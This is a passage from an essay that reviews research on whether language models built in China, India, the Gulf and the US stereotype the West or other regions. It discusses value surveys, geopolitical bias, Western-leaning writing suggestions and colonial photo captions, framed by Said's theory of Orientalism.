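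None of these studies tested whether post-training changes how a model explains events in a country. Fine-tuning may be why a chatbot talks about Japan so often, while the corpus may be why it attributes Lebanon's civil war to ancient loyalties. Researchers could test this directly by asking the base, fine-tuned and final versions of an OLMo model about the wars in Lebanon and Northern Ireland. All three versions would get the same prompt, with worked examples on an unrelated topic such as volcanoes. If the base model already gives cultural causes for the war in Lebanon and institutional ones for the war in Northern Ireland, the corpus is the likely source. If that difference appears only after fine-tuning, the view that models inherited it from Western books would be much harder to defend.

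## Whether models built outside the West describe the West in the same way

Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can show when a stereotype arises in training, but not whose outlook it reflects. To test that, researchers need models from companies outside the West. If stereotypes reflect the outlook of a model's builders, Chinese, Indian and Gulf models should treat their own regions as normal and caricature the West. If the stereotypes come from text that Western and non-Western companies both use, these models should write much as ChatGPT does.

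The caricature of the West we should expect from these models depends on which sense of Occidentalism we use. In Buruma and Margalit's sense, we would expect them to portray the West as soulless. Chen's work suggests that Chinese text will contain both threatening and admirable images of the West. If Carrier and Coronil are right, a Chinese model that learned from Western text could treat Western life as the norm that needs no description.

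The language of the question also matters, because a Chinese model may draw on English sources when it answers in English. Testing each model in two languages helps to separate the possible sources:

| Source of the images | Chinese and American models, both asked in English | One model, asked in English and then in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| The company that built the model | Differ | Similar |
| Text in the language of the question | Similar | Differ |
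| Western text that dominates every corpus | Similar | Similar |

Only a model's descriptions of Western people and places test Occidentalism directly, but most researchers have measured other things, such as how models answer surveys about values or which side they take in political disputes. A model could give the same survey answers as most Americans and still write that Americans are lonely and materialistic, as plenty of Americans do. It could also support Beijing's position on Taiwan and still describe a school in Ohio fairly.

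### Chinese models and American survey answers

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on six dimensions of culture, including individualism and power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave eight models a 24-question survey based on his work. The questions were in English, and the instructions told each model only that it was an average person. They measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the gaps on the six dimensions:

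Distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|

| Model | Developer's country | Distance from US | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 52 | 258 |
| GPT-5 | US | 87 | 237 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 98 | 314 |
| GPT-4.1 | US | 108 | 223 |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 114 | 161 |
| Llama 3.1 | US | 181 | 145 |
| Mistral Large | France | 192 | 218 |
| GPT-4 | US | 195 | 121 |

The two Chinese models, both from DeepSeek, were the furthest from China, and DeepSeek V3.1 was the closest of all to the United States. Only American models were closer to China than to the United States. Mistral Large was closer to the United States than to France, at 224. The DeepSeek models also had the highest individualism scores, 104 and 80, while Claude Opus 4 scored 26.

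The distances are rough, because small changes in an answer have large effects. The individualism score depends on four questions, including how important it is to have a secure job and how important it is to have time for one's personal life. If a model's average answer to one of them moves by one point on the five-point scale, the score moves by 35. Luther and Brown also added a constant to each dimension so that the midpoint of all their results was 50. A model's distance from a country therefore depends partly on which other models and prompts were in the study.

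The result for DeepSeek still held when the same researchers ran new surveys in English and Chinese. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tried six combinations of language and instructions, including asking in Chinese and telling the model to answer as an average Chinese person. In all six, both DeepSeek models gave answers closer to those from the United States than to those from China. The only model whose answers came close to China's was GPT-4.1, an American model, when asked in Chinese.

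This is strong evidence against the idea that a model's values follow its developer's nationality. It best fits the last row of the table of predictions, at least for DeepSeek. GPT-4.1 responded much more to language, and the shared-corpus explanation doesn't account for this difference between the two companies' models.

#### A study that found the opposite

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, reported that models reflect their origins. They put 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences to GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE Bot −0.89. For power distance, GPT-4 scored −1.05 and ERNIE Bot 0.76.

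In one dilemma, a software engineer called Meiling can lead a project that might make her career, but her team needs help to meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to protect most of her time for her own project. ERNIE Bot told her to help the team, because collective success matters more than individual ambition.

The contrast is consistent with models reflecting their builders' outlook, but the study is weak. Its methods section describes the Chinese model as "e.g." ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, which leaves some doubt about which model answered. The researchers asked each question only once. Their finding that GPT-4 closely matches American values also conflicts with both of Luther and Brown's studies, in which GPT-4 was closer to China.

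Other comparisons are mixed. *CDEval* (2023), an early test of cultural dimensions, found a difference in the same direction, with the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B-Chat scoring 0.54 for power distance and GPT-4 scoring 0.24. But in an example from *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), GPT-4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.0 both chose to raise a problem with a senior leader, and both stressed tact and timing. Chinese models may differ from one another as much as they differ from American ones, so comparing one model from each country provides little evidence about either country.

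### Six models for India

India offers a different test because developers made several of its models by adapting Western ones for Indian users. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indian models with six global ones. It used ten questions from the World Values Survey to place each model on a map with two axes, traditional to secular values and survival to self-expression. With the ordinary English prompt, the United States was closer to India on this map than any of the Indian models was.

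The team also used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. For each question, they compared how similar the model's answers were to those of the two countries:

Lean = (similarity to India − similarity to US) / (1 − similarity between India and US)

The scale runs from −1, the strongest possible leaning towards the United States, to +1, the strongest possible leaning towards India. Sarvam-M, one of the best-known Indian models, scored about −0.22. It leaned further towards the United States than Mistral 3.1, the French model its developers had adapted. Two other Indian models also leaned towards the United States, and the remaining three were close to neutral.

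Some of these answers may be mislabelled as American. In a survey on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53 per cent of Indians called it somewhat or very good, and 63 per cent of Americans called it very bad. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, which is much more uniform than American opinion and resembles what a cautious company would want its chatbot to say. Post-training could therefore explain some of the gap between the model's answers and Indian opinion without any special influence from American culture.

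Adapting a model for India often made it worse at Indian customs. In a test of etiquette, Mistral 3.1 judged about 61 per cent of Indian situations correctly. Sarvam-M, which was adapted from it for India, managed about 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. In one example, a guest in India passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 correctly called this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M called it acceptable.

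These results count against the prediction that regional models centre their own region. They do not show whether Sarvam-M caricatures Americans, because a model can lack knowledge of Indian manners and still describe Texas crudely.

### Choices between lives

An American model can also make choices that seem to disfavour Americans. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and inferred from the choices how much they valued each outcome. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some poorer countries above American lives.

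The method assumes that each outcome has an average value *μ* and some random variation *σ*. The probability that the model chooses A over B is then

*P*(A over B) = Φ((*μ*A − *μ*B) / √(*σ*A² + *σ*B²))

where Φ turns a gap on a bell curve into a probability. From these values the researchers calculated exchange rates, such as how many American lives equal one Japanese life.

An exchange rate can make a weak preference look extreme. Suppose value rises by one unit with each tenfold increase in the number of lives, and *σ* is 1 for every outcome. If one country is ahead by 0.3 units, the model chooses it only 58 per cent of the time, but the exchange rate is two lives to one. The model also has to pick one of the two outcomes, so it cannot answer that the lives are equally valuable, and *The silicon gaze* has the same weakness.

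A later study, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), challenged the assumption that such values belong to the model itself. It found that a model ranks countries differently depending on the setting in which someone uses it. The study then repeated the measurements of value in five settings, with 50 outcomes that included deaths averted in seven regions. It concluded that the setting changes a model's values as well as its preferences, so a single exchange rate is a poor summary of how GPT-4o treats Americans.

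Even a stable preference for poorer countries would not be Occidentalism, since it involves no picture of Western life. A model could learn this preference from writing on global health, which often argues that help should go where people are poorest. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, rated people in rich countries as smarter, so a family of models may rank the same countries very differently depending on whether the question is about ability or need.

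### Political disputes between China and the United States

A developer's country matters much more in politics. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one French one on seven topics in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, a study since updated with newer models. They presented each claim in two opposite forms, for example that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and the reverse. If a model agreed with everything, its two scores would cancel out.

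On a scale from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States), the Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the American ones +0.12. Every Chinese model favoured China, while some American models favoured China and others the United States. The gap between the two groups was widest on Taiwan, at 1.50 points, and almost disappeared on the dominance of the dollar, where both groups favoured China's position.

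The language of the questions affected the answers about as much as the developer's country did. All 11 models moved towards China when the questions were in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points. Questions in Portuguese moved them by only 0.12, so the effect is mostly specific to Chinese. This fits an explanation based on Chinese-language text, which Chinese and American companies both use.

The same researchers also asked all 11 models, in English, about cultural values, such as whether tradition matters more than individual autonomy. Every model's answers favoured autonomy, including those from the five Chinese models. A Chinese model's answers can therefore support China's position in a dispute and still express views about personal life that many people would call Western.

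Not all models favor their developer's country on political questions, either. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025), a small study of older models, tested them on four disputes in East Asia. The Korean model consistently supported Korea, the Chinese model supported China less reliably, and the Japanese model showed no clear preference for Japan.

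Chinese and American models both seem to predict that the two countries will disagree. *Echoes of Power* (2025) asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek how far Chinese and American views would diverge on a set of questions. ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme divergence on 30 of them, and DeepSeek on 25. A one-sided answer from either model is therefore probably not due to a lack of information about the other side's view.

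### What models write about the West

Very little published research seems to examine stereotypes of the West in model text in any language. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025), by Huang, Lin and colleagues in Taiwan, comes closest, though its subject is political framing. They turned 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into general questions without names or places, such as one about the wider social effects of layoffs. They put the questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether each answer presented the United States negatively, for instance by using it as the standard example of failure.

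GPT-4o detected such framing in 5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's answers in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), 2.4 per cent in Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and 0.4 per cent in English. It detected none in o3-mini-high's answers in any language.

Chinese-language text alone does not explain DeepSeek's criticism of the United States, because o3-mini-high also answered in Chinese. It did repeat Chinese government positions more often in Simplified Chinese than in English (4.8 per cent against 0.2), so it had clearly learned from some of the same material as DeepSeek. DeepSeek's developers may have added the criticism in post-training or used more Chinese political text in pretraining, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

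Of the 60 negatively framed answers in Simplified Chinese, 34 were about domestic politics or international relations. One presented American budget standoffs as a sign that democracy fails. Only four came from the 336 questions about culture, everyday life and travel, although those questions gave many opportunities to describe the West as soulless. This pattern resembles Chen's official Occidentalism, in which the West serves as a political warning, more than the image of a cold and rootless West that Buruma and Margalit describe.

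Huang and colleagues did not measure how often DeepSeek-R1 used Japan, India or China itself as a bad example, which limits what the rates can show. If the model criticised every foreign government at the same rate, the result would be evidence of caution about China rather than of a particular view of the United States.

Luther and Brown's first study offers another clue, although they did not design it to study images of Americans. They also told each model to answer as an average person from the United States. This brought the answers of all six Western models closer to real American answers but moved those of both DeepSeek models further away. DeepSeek V3.1's distance from the real answers rose from 52 to 98, so its default answers were closer to them than the answers it gave as an American.

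DeepSeek V3.1 portrayed Americans as less accepting of unequal power than its average person (26 against 40), while DeepSeek V3 portrayed them as more accepting (47 against 17). If these differences came from a fixed caricature of Americans, both models should have moved in the same direction.

Research on Arabic text has mostly looked at images of Arabs. For *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), researchers asked models in Arabic for stories about characters with Arab and Western names, and compared the adjectives. The models associated Arab men's names with poverty and tradition. A study of Occidentalism would need stories like those about the Western characters, but the researchers were looking for prejudice against Arabs, and describing Western characters as less poor hardly dehumanises them.

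*Desert Camels and Oil Sheikhs* (2024) also compared Arabs with Westerners, but its test prompts were based on Western stereotypes about Arabs, such as the oppression of women and hostility to modern life. Such prompts can show whether a model portrays Arabs negatively, but not whether it portrays Westerners as godless or greedy, because none of them cover those stereotypes. The study in which Falcon, a Gulf model, scored worse than GPT-4 tested descriptions of the Middle East, so it does not show how Gulf models describe the West either.

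#### A direct test

Researchers could test this directly by asking Chinese, Indian, Arab and American models a question that invites a cultural explanation, such as why many elderly Americans live in care homes. A model could give a cultural cause, such as Americans valuing independence more than family. It could also give practical causes, such as children living far away, both partners working and few houses having room for a relative who needs constant care. Researchers could ask the question in English, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, and count how many of the causes in each answer are cultural.

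Researchers would also need to ask the same question about elderly people in Shanghai, Mumbai and Cairo. If Chinese models attribute American care homes to cold families and Chinese ones to housing and migration, in both English and Chinese, the builder's outlook is the likely source. If every model follows this pattern in Chinese but none does in English, the source is probably Chinese-language text. If all the models give practical reasons for Ohio and cultural ones for Cairo, the Western self-image that Carrier and Coronil described has spread to companies outside the West.

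### Self-Orientalism or shared data

Some regional models describe their own region as a foreign visitor might. Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write short pieces on subjects such as their favourite food and festival, most of them with suggestions from GPT-4o or the Indian model Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian; they included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue, a custom of the American Independence Day.

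Telling Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian but didn't change its style. It wrote of "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite". Even without that instruction, it had used phrases such as "naan bread" and "namaz prayers". Naan is a bread and namaz is prayer, so adding "bread" and "prayers" helps only readers who don't know this. Like the explanations in brackets in *CULTURE-GEN*, the added words imply a foreign reader, although the reader here was an Indian writing about their own life.

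In *Chinese History and the Question of Orientalism* (1996), Arif Dirlik, a historian of modern China, kept Said's account of Orientalist images but argued that Europeans had not produced them alone. Asian scholars and officials had helped to make these images, and many adopted them as descriptions of themselves, often for their own purposes. Dirlik called this self-Orientalism. For example, Chinese nationalists could accept the claim that China had one ancient and unchanging culture, and present it as a source of pride.

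On this reading, Sarvam-M's prose continues a long history of Indians describing India in English for foreigners. India's tourist board has promoted the country abroad in similar language for years. A developer who promises a model with Indian culture may also want it to sound recognisably Indian, and mentioning festivals and spices is an easy way to do that.

The simpler explanation is that regional models share data and base models with Western ones. Sarvam-M was built from Mistral 3.1. Agarwal and colleagues report that three of the other Indian models were trained on example answers that their developers had machine-translated from English. A model trained on translated American examples could suggest a barbecue even if no one in India chose that image of the United States.

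Krutrim-2 also leaned towards American opinion, even though an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch, so shared base models are not the whole explanation. Pretraining a new model still requires a lot of text, and the web has far more text in English than in Hindi.

Chinese companies are in a similar position, even with much larger budgets. In *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, Wang, Jo and Mimno (2026) compared six Chinese models with four Western ones in 21 languages and varieties. The two groups did well and badly in nearly the same languages, with a correlation of 0.93. Chinese models were better at Mandarin, but they handled French and German well and sometimes failed to recognise Uyghur or Kazakh, which are minority languages in China. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies everywhere use similar data and compete on the same, mostly English, tests. One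 of the six Chinese models was adapted from Meta's Llama.

Shared data is the better explanation for the survey answers and the barbecue example, because it accounts for both without assuming anything about how Indian or Chinese developers see themselves. Self-Orientalism is more plausible for the descriptions of spices, but only if people in India wrote or selected that kind of prose. Giving the same writing tasks to Mistral 3.1 would help settle this. If it already writes about spices that tell a story, Sarvam-M probably inherited such phrases. If they appear only after training on examples by Indian writers, Dirlik's account would fit better. The essays that 24 of the participants wrote without AI would also show how often Indians describe their own food this way.

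## Whether Said's argument about power carries over

Said's theory was partly about who gets to describe whom. Shared training data may explain why an Indian model writes like an American one, but it doesn't explain why a company's model is describing Indian food to Indians. Word counts can't answer questions about that kind of power. Even if a model mentioned snow in Finland as often as sand in Egypt, the counts would not show whether Finns could get the description changed more easily than Egyptians could.

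Said gave the example of the French novelist Gustave Flaubert, who met an Egyptian courtesan, Kuchuk Hanem, and turned her into a widely influential model of the Oriental woman. Readers never got her account of her feelings or history. "He spoke for and represented her," Said wrote. Flaubert was foreign, male and comparatively wealthy, and Said thought these facts allowed him to tell readers how she was "typically Oriental". These facts would have given him the same advantage even if every detail had been accurate.

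Said rejected the idea that insiders necessarily have a privileged position. On his view, people other than Egyptians may write about Egypt, and an American company does nothing wrong merely by building a model that describes Cairo. His objection depends on whether people in Cairo can answer on anything like equal terms. In 1985, Said wrote that the Orient had been Europe's "silent Other" and not its interlocutor.

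### The case for the comparison

A few companies build most of the chatbots that people use, and they sell them in the places the chatbots describe. Edward Lane wrote his book about modern Egyptians for English readers, and few Egyptians of his time would have seen it. An Egyptian student who now asks a chatbot about Egyptian politics gets a description of her country from a foreign company's product.

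Said had noticed something similar in the 1970s, when he wrote that the modern Orient "participates in its own Orientalizing". He complained that American mass media supplied Arab audiences with images of the Orient, so that an Arab might come to see himself as the kind of "Arab" Hollywood put out.

The text also has no visible author. Lane's readers knew his name and nationality and could take both into account, whereas a chatbot's reply carries only a company's brand. Many chatbots now link to web pages, which helps readers check facts, but a link does not show who decided that a civil war needed a cultural explanation, and quite possibly nobody did. Said thought that Orientalist language typically hides its origins, and a chatbot's prose hides them more thoroughly than Lane's did.

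People from formerly colonised countries help to make the models, as OpenAI's early contractors in Southeast Asia did. A contractor in Manila can prefer one answer to another, but the company writes the guidelines and decides what to do with the preference. Said described a comparable arrangement in American universities, where "native informants" taught most elementary courses in Oriental languages while other people held nearly all the power.

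Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) make an early version of this case in *Decolonial AI*. They use "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. They borrow "metropole", the ruling centre of an empire, to describe today's technology corporations, and place consumers and civil society at the periphery. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so they were writing partly about their own employer.

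The paper's examples concern who bears the risks of a technology and who sets its rules. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain. In 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign an international declaration on data flows. None of the examples is about what a model writes about a place, so the paper offers a way of thinking about chatbot text but no evidence about it.

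The comparison with an empire has a gap, because it also puts users in Ohio at the periphery, since they can't rewrite the model either. But voters in Ohio, unlike Egyptians, help elect the politicians who can regulate American companies. This is probably the best reason to think the two groups of users have unequal power, though it concerns law more than the text the model writes.

Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn that a model of centre and periphery can reduce the world to "West and the rest", and that critics may end up "speaking for the oppressed". A researcher makes the second mistake by deciding for Egyptians which descriptions should offend them.

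### Suggestions in somebody else's essay

The best evidence on how a model affects people's descriptions of themselves comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans, all of whom had lived their whole lives in one country. Each person wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions were up to ten words long and appeared in grey after the cursor, and participants could accept them by pressing tab.

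GPT-4o had no information about where the writer lived. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. All but one of the public figures it first suggested to the Indian writers were Western.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American texts (1 = identical) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Program's accuracy in guessing the writer's country | 90.6% | 83.5% |
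| The same, for emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The result for emails is the most striking, because a request for leave has no references to things like biryani or Diwali that would identify the writer as Indian. Indians made up 55 per cent of the people who saw suggestions, so a program that always guessed "Indian" would have been right almost as often as one that used the text of the emails. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, because the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian texts.

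The team compared texts written with GPT-4o's suggestions in each country with unaided texts from the other, to see how far each group had moved towards the other. Indians using GPT-4o moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans using it moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12.

Both shifts are small, and part of the difference between them may come from how much help people accepted. GPT-4o wrote about 53 per cent of the characters in the Indians' texts, compared with 42 per cent in the Americans'. If the model has a bland style of its own, the writing of people who use it more will change more. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance is itself part of the cultural difference. That is fair as a description of the harm, but it doesn't settle whether people's writing moved towards American writing or towards GPT-4o's own style. Texts also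 became more alike within each country, which fits the second possibility.

For example, one Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned earthen lamps, worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family, and four days of sweets and firecrackers. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of a "traditional Indian breakfast", "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and a time of "happiness and warmth". A writer without suggestions cooked biryani in the Malabar style and served it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Text written with suggestions described biryani as having "rich flavors and spices" and being made with "aromatic" rice.

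Flaubert signed his description, so readers knew it was his. Here, a model supplied about half of the text, but the result reads as an Indian's account of an Indian festival.

#### Who saved more time

The paper's abstract states that the suggestions gave Americans greater efficiency gains, but Indians saved 35 per cent of their time and Americans 30 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

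The claim rests on a different measure, which divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 0.5 words a second, someone who accepts four suggestions scores 0.125 and someone who accepts six scores 0.083. The measure also uses total speed rather than the speed gained from suggestions, so it favours people who were already fast, and the Americans were faster without any help.

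The Indians did have to edit slightly more, changing at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5 per cent of texts, against 59.4 per cent for the Americans. The extra editing could be a disadvantage of using a tool made for somebody else, but it is small, and it did not leave them with a smaller saving.

### Captions for colonial photographs

Some of the people whom models describe can't answer. In July 2024, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues gave the image-generation service Midjourney 100 photographs of "human zoos" and collected 3,839 captions it wrote about them (*‘We can see a savage’*, 2025). Human zoos were exhibitions, most of them between the 1870s and the 1930s, where Europeans and Americans paid to look at colonised people.

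They calculated their percentages from 2,000 of these, twenty for each photograph. They found essentialism in 41.6 per cent and cultural erasure, which includes misidentifying people or ignoring what was done to them, in 54.5 per cent. Smaller shares presented people as strange or threatening (28.4 per cent), as childlike (26.8 per cent) or as animals or objects (11.1 per cent).

One photograph shows six people from the Congo, aged 18 to 31, whom a game hunter brought to London in 1905. He took eight people there in all, and half of them died during the exhibitions. Captions called the adults children and described the hunter, who had kidnapped them, as a "caretaker" and a "teacher". Another photograph, from Brussels in 1958, shows a white crowd feeding a Congolese girl who is behind a fence, and a caption presented it as a scene of inclusion. These captions make colonial rule look like kindness,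 which is close to what Said meant when he described writing that supports power.

The percentages are less informative than the examples because the source images were colonial. The organisers had chosen the costumes, huts and poses to make people look primitive, so a caption that only lists what is visible will repeat some of their staging. The coding was also strict. The word "traditional" could count as essentialism, and a reference to skirts made from grass could count as erasure because it named the material but not its significance.

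Midjourney also made mistakes that have little to do with empire. It identified the director of the Berlin Zoo as the Confederate general Robert E. Lee and called one exhibited person a "zucchini warrior". To separate colonial habits from general captioning errors, the team would have needed comparison photographs from the same decades, such as Bavarian villagers in costume and portraits that African photographers took of paying customers. If Midjourney also labelled the Bavarians as cavemen or vegetables, much of the erasure would be bad captioning. The colonial reading would be much stronger if it described the African customers as "tribal" even when they wore suits.

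The captions show that a commercial product could still produce the word "savages" in 2024, even though Midjourney's filters had rejected another 34 photographs. They don't measure how often a chatbot would write this way about a living person.

### What users can do that Kuchuk Hanem could not

A chatbot's user can object to an answer and ask for another, which is a large difference from Kuchuk Hanem, who had no chance to correct Flaubert's manuscript. The Indian writers used this freedom, and none of them ended up writing about the first public figure GPT-4o suggested.

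The users resisted the suggested names more than the phrasing. A fan of the Indian actor Shah Rukh Khan will notice when the software suggests Sylvester Stallone, but the phrase "joyous celebrations" is easy to accept because nothing in it is wrong. A user has to doubt the account on the screen before asking for another, and an autocomplete tool provides no place to ask. Few users probably have that doubt, although none of these researchers counted how many do.

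Asking the model to adjust may not help much either. When Agarwal and colleagues told the Indian model Sarvam-M that the writer was Indian, the essays written with its help were barely more similar to those Indians wrote unaided (an average similarity of 0.578, against 0.575 without the instruction). If a user challenges a chatbot directly, it may just add a disclaimer.

Users can also write in Arabic or Hindi, and models then tend to choose examples from places where the language is spoken. This weakens the comparison with Said's institutions, though he doubted that using a local language was enough to keep out stereotypes. He complained that books and journals in Arabic were full of second-hand analyses of "the Arab mind" by Arabs. Indian models trained on translated English answers also risk repeating second-hand stereotypes. The writing experiment was entirely in English, so its results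 may not hold for people writing in their first language.

Many people in Cairo can publish a reply online, which gives them a much larger audience than Kuchuk Hanem had. But they can't decide whether a company trains a model on the reply, or how much weight it gets relative to the rest of the corpus.

### Sales and rule

Companies sell chatbots to make money, and nobody has to obey one. A colonial official did not need Egyptians to like his reports, but a company that annoys Indian customers may lose them to a competitor. Companies therefore have more reason to correct mistakes that their customers notice than to correct a flattering style that customers accept.

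Said's theory can apply even to companies that have no wish to rule. He denied that Orientalism expressed "some nefarious 'Western' imperialist plot". He relied on the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who distinguished direct domination by the state from hegemony, the leadership that some ideas gain through schools, families and other voluntary institutions. Hegemony works by consent, and a user who presses the tab key to accept a model's suggestion is consenting in a fairly literal sense. Said also wrote that representations serve purposes in a particular economic setting, so he is unlikely to have excluded a product because it was for sale.

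The American sociologist Ruha Benjamin, whom Mohamed and colleagues quote, similarly argues that recent technology perpetuates racial inequity because the people who design and adopt it "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism".

Although intent is unnecessary, it still has to be shown that anyone is ruling. Snouck Hurgronje's writing had a known route to policy, because he also advised the Dutch government. A comparable case today would be an asylum officer who relies on a chatbot's account of Syrian culture, or a bank that uses one to judge borrowers in Lagos. None of the studies of cultural description traces a route from the text to a decision.

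If the companies that build language models have no connection with government, hegemony is the part of Said's argument that fits them. Said also described Orientalism as an institution for ruling the Orient, and the connection with government distinguished this sense of the term from Orientalism as a style of thought. If the companies counted as such an institution without that connection, every film studio and travel agency would count too.

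### Readers' beliefs and people's own words

A model's description of India could do harm by giving people elsewhere a false or demeaning idea of Indians, or by changing how Indians describe themselves. The experiment with GPT-4o measured a short-term version of the second effect. The model's suggestions changed what Indians wrote about their own lives, at least while the suggestions were on the screen.

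Neither study measured effects on readers. In a summary of the caption research, Alenichev and colleagues write that such captions reinforce racist stereotypes and reshape public understanding of history. That may well be true, but they analysed only the captions. To test it, they would have to show people the photographs with different captions and ask what they believed about the people pictured.

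People's words can change without a change in how they see their own culture. Agarwal and colleagues worry that constant Western suggestions could make people feel inferior or lose their identity. The worry is reasonable, since they cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's own views. But Agarwal and colleagues' own evidence on preferences is thin. Three Indian participants chose sushi as their favourite food, all of them in the group with suggestions, but that group was larger, and chance alone would put all three in it about one time in five. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 essays without suggestions and 16 of 36 with them, a difference that could also easily be due to chance.

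The team may already have data for a first check. Every participant filled in a survey of personal values after the writing tasks, and the researchers used it to confirm that Indians and Americans differed. They could also compare the answers of Indians who saw suggestions with those of Indians who did not. Four short texts are unlikely to change anyone's values, so a fair test would follow people who use such a tool every day for months.

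The two kinds of harm could also reinforce each other. If Indians post essays like the one about Diwali online, foreign readers will take "joyous celebrations" as an Indian's own description, and companies may train the next models on those essays. A reader who distrusts Flaubert on Egypt can look for an Egyptian writer instead, but this helps less if the Egyptian writer has accepted the same suggestions from a model.
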